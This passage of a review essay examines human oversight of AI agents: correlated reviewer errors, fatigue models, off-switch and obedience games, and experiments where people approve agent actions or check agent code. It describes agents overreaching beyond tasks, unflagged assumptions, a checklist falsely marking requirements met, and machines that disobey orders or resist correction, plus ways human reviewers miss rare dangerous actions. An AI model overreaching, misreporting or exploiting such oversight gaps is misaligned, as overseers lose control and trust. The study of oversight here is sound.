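Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, both will miss 16% of errors if ρ is zero, 23% if it is 0.3 and 40% if it is 1.

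The team applied this to AI checking AI. They had 15 language models judge true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. People often suggest pairing models from different families because they expect them to make different mistakes. In one set of measurements, this lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More accurate checking helped more. When the team read the models' internal states instead of their written answers, shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the errors were at least as correlated as before.

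Better models may not solve the problem of overlapping mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A company that has one model check another's refunds therefore can't reliably estimate how often both will miss an error by multiplying their miss rates.

This may give people an advantage as reviewers, since they learn differently from language models and may miss different things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument with two cautions. Even programmers who work separately make the same mistakes, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. And whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular machine's should be measured, because a badly organised review can easily destroy that independence.

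Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Usually, something the first nurse had said or done influenced the second, and checks influenced in this way did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before learning what the first nurse concluded. A refund clerk could likewise read the order record before the agent's recommendation. If the clerk reads the agent's summary at all four steps, the four checks may catch few more errors than one check would.

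### When more review makes the reviewer worse

The inequality treats the catch rate as fixed, but a person who reviews more may catch less. If full review tired the jewellery shop's clerks so that they caught 50% of errors instead of 60%, it would cost $6,000 a day, against $5,300 for reviewing the riskiest tenth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation around this possibility, for a programming agent whose risky actions go to a person for approval. It works in four steps:

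1. Turan wrote out 125 actions that such an agent might take, with many deliberately hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The 83 actions outside the safe group count as dangerous.
2. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the reviewer, which Turan calls escalation.
3. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a set capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, for example, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.
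4. Dangerous actions can get through because the software never escalated them or because a tired reviewer approved them. Turan varied the threshold and added up both kinds of miss.

Escalating more actions helps at first, because the reviewer sees dangerous actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. Past a certain point, it mostly adds routine requests, which use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the software escalated 64% of all actions. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. With a capacity of 10, the best rate was also 64%, which let through 56% of dangerous actions instead of 69%. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, which let through 22% instead of 39%.

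The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The simulation shows that more oversight *could* make a system less safe, but it is not evidence that 64% or 72% is the right figure for any real team. It also relies on one small set of actions that Turan labelled alone. When three AI personas labelled the same set, they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is generous because rested people make mistakes too.

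The curve also leaves out recovery. Reliability depends on the total number of reviews so far, so the simulated reviewer never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. If the capacity were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire, and escalating everything would catch every dangerous action. So the model is an argument against overloading reviewers, but an organisation that can afford enough of them could still check everything.

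*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a practical version of the same idea. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long they spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This keeps a person involved while allowing for their limited attention, but it gives up some of the agents' speed.

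### When to interrupt a long task

When an agent works through many steps, users have to decide when to check its work as well as how much. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use AI agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When something went wrong, the users typically *confirmed* whether the result looked right, *diagnosed* the problem by reading through the steps from the beginning, *corrected* the agent, and then waited while it *redid* the work from that point.

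The team turned this into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. It assumes that each step succeeds with some probability and that once one step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too. For each possible next checkpoint, the calculation adds up:

- the time to confirm the result;
- the chance that every step since the last checkpoint was right, multiplied by the time that the rest of the task will then take;
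- for each place where the first error could be, the chance of an error there, multiplied by the time to diagnose it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task.

An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best checkpoint after each step.

One of the team's test tasks was a shopping trip of eight steps, each taking 20 seconds and succeeding 87.5% of the time. The chance of getting all eight right is 34%. If the agent makes a mistake at step two and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step four, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds, and then continues. The extra check avoids 80 seconds of repeated work, so it saves time overall if confirming takes less than 80 seconds.

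How often to check depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the fastest schedule had a check at nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it had a single check at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the others, the checks clustered around them. So the model supports nearly continuous oversight for an unreliable agent and much less for a reliable one. A very long task could need several checks even at 99%, because small chances of error add up over hundreds of steps.

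The team then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 preferred it. With the schedule, tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle about 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more.

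This is good evidence that well-placed checks can save time compared with waiting until the end. It is weaker evidence against checking every step, because nobody in the test did that. The team compared other schedules only in simulations, where a moderate number of checks was faster than very few or very many.

The model also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it and find the cause. In the team's preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model measures only the time errors take to fix. Redoing an online shopping basket takes a few minutes, but a refund agent can't reverse a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in future versions, and requiring a check on high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems.

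*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) uses a more general measure of loss, which combines the cost of oversight with how far the final work departs from what the person wanted. It can help someone decide where to put a limited number of checks. But it assumes that a person can't review every stage, so it can't show whether doing so would be better.

### When to defer to a fallible person

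All of this assumes that the agent stops when a person tells it to. Researchers have also studied when an agent that shares its user's goals would do better to defer than to act by itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The machine aims to benefit the person but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to them.

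Suppose a machine is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth $100 to a person and a 20% chance of doing $200 of harm. Acting at once is worth $40 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the machine waits for a person who always decides correctly, only the good actions go ahead, so waiting is worth $80 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

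But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly a third of the time, waiting in this example is worth $40, the same as acting at once, and with more mistakes it is worth less. The more likely the action is to be good, the lower the person's error rate must be for waiting to be better. If the action has a 95% chance of being good, the person must err less than about 10% of the time. This condition is the earlier inequality with the cost of review set to zero.

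The paper treats human error more gently, since its imperfect person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly that chance rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions track the action's true value, and less when the machine has good reason for confidence and the person often overrules it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

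A designer could make a machine defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value. The loss grew when the machine had more options to choose from.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is rarely true of an overseer of AI agents. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files, and it knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system the computer runs. Each combination is equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

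| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user then knows that the code is new whenever the assistant asks. Even a perfectly rational overseer can therefore do worse when asked about everything.

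Letting the assistant share what it knows works better than having it ask less often. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could allow only the two matching combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. So seeing the order record may help a refund clerk more than changing how often the agent asks. However, adding only a little communication can have the odd effect of making it optimal for the AI to defer less.

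Both games leave out the time and effort of asking, which favours deferring. They also assume that the machine correctly understands the person it serves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's objection that a machine with mistaken beliefs about the person's values or rationality may resist correction even in a setting designed to prevent this.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much such mistakes matter, using a model in which a person repeatedly gives a robot orders and sometimes chooses badly. An obedient robot follows every order. A second robot uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does what it estimates would serve those wants best. If its model of the person is correct, the best version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever the person is less than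 perfectly rational. Full obedience therefore limits the results to what the person's own decisions can achieve.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. A refund agent, for example, might weigh an item's price and the shop's deadline for returns but have no concept of customer loyalty. If a manager ordered it to accept a late return from someone who had shopped there for twenty years, the agent would judge the order a mistake, and overruling it would lose the shop a good customer. In the team's simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm and made the robots more obedient.

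Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect the problem. The robot obeys the first several orders while calculating how often it would have followed a first order from the person if it had acted on its own model. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always follow that first order if it uses one common method of estimation. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this protected robots with missing features and did not reduce the others' long-run performance. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

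## Experiments in which people supervise AI agents

The formal models take the catch rate as given. Measuring it requires knowing which of an agent's actions are bad, so experimenters usually plant bad actions or use tasks with known answers, then count how many errors people stop. Most experiments of this kind with AI agents date from 2026. In the largest, people stopped about one in seven bad actions, and in another they stopped about three in five. An organisation that wants to predict how well its own overseers will perform needs to know why these rates differ so much.

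### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the largest experiment before it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment with an agent that asked their permission before it ran commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it could not do any damage.

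The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlap as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain would have been small because the tester caught so few commands. The tester's misses were nearly independent of auto mode's, with a correlation of only about 0.09 by the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana set out. People hope for that kind of independence from a human reviewer, but a reviewer who catches so little adds almost nothing even with it.

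Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized, and the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

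The low initial catch rate is probably more important than its later decline. Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes until it got tired, but about five in six of these testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If fatigue explains the later decline, rest breaks would at best bring the catch rate back to 17%. In the jewellery shop, where a clerk has to catch 10% of errors to be worth the wage, a clerk who catches 13.6% would save $360 a day, and one who catches 5% would lose $500 a day.

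There are good reasons not to generalize from the 13.6% figure. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own software. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, in which case approving the command was careless but not foolish. Anthropic's records of real sessions support the experiment's result, though they are a different kind of evidence.

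The published results also don't include how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, so the 89% alone doesn't show how well auto mode would serve a working programmer.

### Approving actions that go beyond the task

People did much better in an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as finding trip confirmations in an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. The day's task required 11 of these actions. Yan calls the other seven overreach because they went beyond the task. One of them was reading the user's bank transactions to help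 with the trip budget.

The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Software picks the actions.** A language model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant. 44 people worked this way.
- **Rules set in advance.** 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

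People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% when software picked the actions and 40% with rules set in advance. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimates that approving each action blocked 20 percentage points more than setting rules (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). People who approved each action still let through 94% of the actions that the task required.

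Yan calls the second arrangement automated review, but the model could only allow an action or pass it to the participant, not block it. It passed the participant all seven cases of overreach and three required actions: binning a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants therefore still saw every action that went beyond the task, and approved 46% of them. This is selective oversight, with software choosing what people review, so the 54% of overreach that was stopped mostly reflects human decisions. Had the model blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed.

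The comparison between the first two arrangements is the most useful for choosing between continuous and selective oversight. Software reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and the average time spent on decisions from 142 to 120 seconds, but people blocked slightly less overreach. That difference of six points could easily be chance in groups this small, and Yan's analysis compares each arrangement with the rules, not with the other. The model had found all seven bad actions, which is the most favorable situation for selective oversight, since people can't object to an action they never see.

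Rules did badly for a different reason from the one a designer might expect. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead did so because a rule allowed them. Participants had chosen "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved 133 actions. The approval rate was higher than in the other groups for all seven:

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Software picks | Own rules, when set to ask |
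|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
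| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

Part of this difference may arise because the strictest participants had already banned some actions, which left more lenient people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain much of the difference for purchases, where 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask me first". Yan leaves the cause open. Another result suggests that people choose "ask" even when a stricter rule would have no drawback. Choosing "never" would have blocked every attempt to read private data without stopping any required action. Still, 23 of the 35 preferred to decide each time, though they didn't know in advance what would happen that day.

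Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if it does no harm. Some participants may have been glad to have the assistant call the airport, so approving overreach is not always a mistake. Some approvals do look inconsistent, though. In 56 cases, people in the rules group had said beforehand that an assistant should never do that kind of thing, but they approved 24 of those actions when asked. They may have changed their minds about the particular case or paid too little attention to it.

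Nineteen people joined the rules group after the original recruitment, without random assignment. When Yan left them out, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action grew to 25 points, so they don't account for the result. The larger limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

### Why the two results are so far apart

One prompt in the whole session was dangerous in Anthropic's experiment, while seven of the 18 actions in Yan's were overreach. Psychologists have found that people are much more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the standard demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when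 it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%.

The result was even starker in a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of those 30 kinds, compared with 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

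Researchers have proposed more than one cause for people missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they want before they report a target. Shorter shifts might help an employer whose clerks miss errors because their attention wanders. But if clerks have learned to expect no errors, rest won't change that expectation, and they need to find some errors now and then.

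Remedies for missing rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one helped people detect more rare targets. It gave them bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets with feedback among the ordinary trials helped, but mainly for the kind of target that the experimenters had planted. Planted errors might therefore help a refund clerk too, but if the shop plants only wrong amounts, the clerk may get better at spotting those and no better at spotting stolen accounts.

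Rarity can't fully explain the misses. Even when only 1% of pictures contained a target, people in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The testers also did badly early on, before they had seen enough safe prompts to start expecting only safe ones, although many may have brought that expectation from previous work. Searching a picture for an object also differs from judging what a command will do.

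The wording of the prompts probably made a large difference. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that anyone can evaluate, such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers saw commands. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, but testers had to read them and understand their effect to recognize the danger.

The gap is more surprising because the professional testers did far worse than people from outside the software industry. The most likely reason is that the two groups had different tasks. The testers had coding work to do, which each prompt interrupted, while Yan's participants only had to make decisions. The instructions also compared their role to supervising a new assistant. Before they began, they had answered eight questions on matters such as whether an assistant should buy optional extras without being asked, which must have made them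 think about overreach.

One difference, however, probably narrowed the gap between the two results. Hardly anybody wants a destructive command to run, but a traveller might reasonably accept the $12 insurance in Yan's experiment. If all the planted actions in that experiment had been unwanted, people would probably have blocked more than 60% of them.

Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Repeating Yan's simulated day with one overreach action among a hundred ordinary ones would be an inexpensive first test. For now, results will probably be closer to Anthropic's where bad actions are rare, prompts are technical and approval is a side task, as in much present work with agents. A dedicated overseer who gets readable requests might do considerably better.

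### Supervising the plan and watching the screen

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person engaged with that work. Forty-eight participants used them in a live web environment.

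The choice of strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Strategies based on a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to intervene when one occurred didn't improve as much. In the refund shop, a clerk and an agent might agree in advance that payments go only to the card the customer used. Fewer payments would then go to the wrong place, but the clerk would be no quicker to notice one that did.

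Chen and colleagues also found that people who kept the controls intervened only when the risky moment looked like one that called for judgment. They conclude that involving people as much as possible does not by itself make oversight effective. That counts against a simple version of continuous oversight, in which more approvals always mean more safety, but it also supports having a person at the planning stage. An organisation could act on both points by putting most of its human effort into the plan and a few marked decisions.

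Live supervision can also protect people from *dark patterns*, which are page designs that steer visitors into choices, for instance with a pre-ticked box for an extra. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised a web agent. Some avoided a manipulation without recognizing it.

This protection required participants to divide their attention between the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other, and several acknowledged that their focus had narrowed. They also disliked it when the agent chose among several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked before sensitive steps such as placing an order. Overseers can therefore see every action without being consulted on the choices that matter most to them.

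### Reading the agent's record

An overseer who didn't watch an agent work can still check the record of what it did before relying on the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and records its steps, explanations and screenshots.

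In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the agent, as they might at work. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping basket, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

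The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. This slightly favours watching continuously, since someone who looks only at the final figure has no reason to suspect the assumption. But it also shows that when the agent doesn't flag an important choice, whether anyone notices can depend on luck.

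The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. An agent can do that and still be wrong. A refund agent, for example, could open the right files in the right order but misread a date.

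For the third study, the team built the checklist into the full record and tested it on 12 new people. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the old display to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers.

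People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 before. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The checklist may help to explain this, because it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

The study had 12 participants, so its results are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The study therefore doesn't rule out that better displays could raise the catch rate. It does give organisations a reason to measure how many errors users catch before judging a display successful because users find it faster and more reassuring.

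### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how checking fails. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

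People found visible failures easily, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived (79%), the person still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Hardly any of this was plain laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something to check the code beyond running the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

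1. In 40 cases, the person examined a risk that belonged to the particular task. Most of the others did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.
2. In 35 of those 40, the check produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
3. In 30 of the 35, the person understood what the evidence meant.
4. In 26 of the 30, they fixed the defect. People fixed two more defects by other routes.

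In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't expose the error, and neither could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero, but the overseer had to think of that case. Zhou and colleagues' model of when to check an agent's work assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it, but in this task looking at a result was easier than working out which case to test.

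More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. There was no such relationship with experience using AI agents. For employers choosing overseers, this suggests that skill in the work being overseen matters more than experience with AI agents. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair.

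The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. This suggests that feedback and planted errors could help supervisors catch defects, although practice and suspicion of the experiment may also have contributed to the rise. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

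A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that holds up, one correct task is enough to restore misplaced trust, but the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% average depends on the defects used and isn't a general rate for programmers.

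### From an hour in the laboratory to months of work

None of these experiments followed an overseer for as long as a week. Their great strength is that the experimenters knew which actions were bad, whereas a company reviewing its own records usually doesn't. The experiments can show that a particular kind of oversight fails under particular conditions and, where participants were randomly assigned, which of two arrangements works better. They can't give a catch rate that an employer could use to plan for the next year.

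Some features of the experiments probably made people supervise worse than they would at work. Nobody's own money or files were at risk, and one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully. Nobody had months to learn what a particular agent tends to get wrong. The experiments also used almost none of the measures that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend for overseers.

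Other features of these experiments make people look like better overseers than they would be in practice. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Yan and Dissanayake and their colleagues, between a third and two thirds of the cases contained something wrong. An agent in everyday use may go a long time between serious mistakes, and overseers grow more trusting in response. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* tended to step back as their confidence in an agent grew. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Silent defects pass the tests, so developers who assume this can miss them. An hour-long experiment also can't detect the gradual loss of skill that the same paper warns about.

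Interviews cover longer experience but have their own limitations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who supervise agents in their jobs. Twelve worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, for which live monitoring was optional and later review was easy. People's accounts of their own vigilance are also weak evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of survey respondents said that they paid close attention to permission requests. They may be right, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, so an employer shouldn't accept an overseer's assurance in place of a test.

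A direct test of continuous oversight would take place in ordinary work. The refund shop could randomly assign clerks to check either every refund or only those that software flags, and plant harmless errors in both streams at a realistic rate. At one planted error per 1,000 refunds, each group would have to handle 100,000 refunds to get 100 planted errors, which is 100 days of work at 1,000 refunds a day. That would be enough to estimate each group's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors would keep the clerks more alert, so the measured rate would apply only while the shop kept planting them.

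## Experiments in which people review AI judgments about patients and applicants

Hospitals, banks and employers often use software to make a single judgment about a person, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and have a member of staff make every decision. This is easier than approving an agent's actions one after another, because the reviewer has one judgment to assess and usually knows the subject. Human review therefore has a better chance of working in experiments on these decisions than in most work with agents. There are also many more of these experiments than experiments with agents.

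### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

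The experiments used different scores, so the team converted them to a common measure, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). It is tempting to conclude that the AI would do better without the person, but the result doesn't show that, because "the better of the two" is sometimes the AI and sometimes the person. Two of the experiments make this clear:

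- In one, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people with the AI's help managed 69%.
- In another, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The AI's own summaries scored 4.7 out of 7, people writing alone scored 5.8, and the edited summaries scored 5.5.

Both combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Removing the person would have improved the hotel reviews but made the summaries worse.

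The full results separate these cases:

| People and AI together, compared with | All 370 results | AI better alone (249) | Person better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.73 | +0.39 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.53 | +0.39 |

The middle row, which compares the combination with the AI alone, is the relevant one for an organisation deciding whether to keep a reviewer. On average the combination beat the AI alone by 0.30, but the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. The average is also of little use because it mixes two opposite results. Adding a person made results worse in experiments where the AI was better than the person, and improved them by 2.20 where the person was better. Most of that gain reflects human skill, since people in those experiments did far better than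 the AI even without its help.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between set options or gave a number, the human-AI combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. Most decisions about patients and applicants are of this type. When people created something open-ended, such as a text, the combination scored 0.19 above the better of the two, though that difference could be chance.

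Most of these experiments also count all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few very harmful mistakes. Many people want an overseer mainly to prevent such mistakes, and average accuracy can't show whether overseers do so.

The AI in these experiments is now old, and little of it was generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments, and it rests on only 171 results. The other 91% don't include the AI's performance by itself, so they can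 show that AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

### How often a reviewer must be right to overrule the AI

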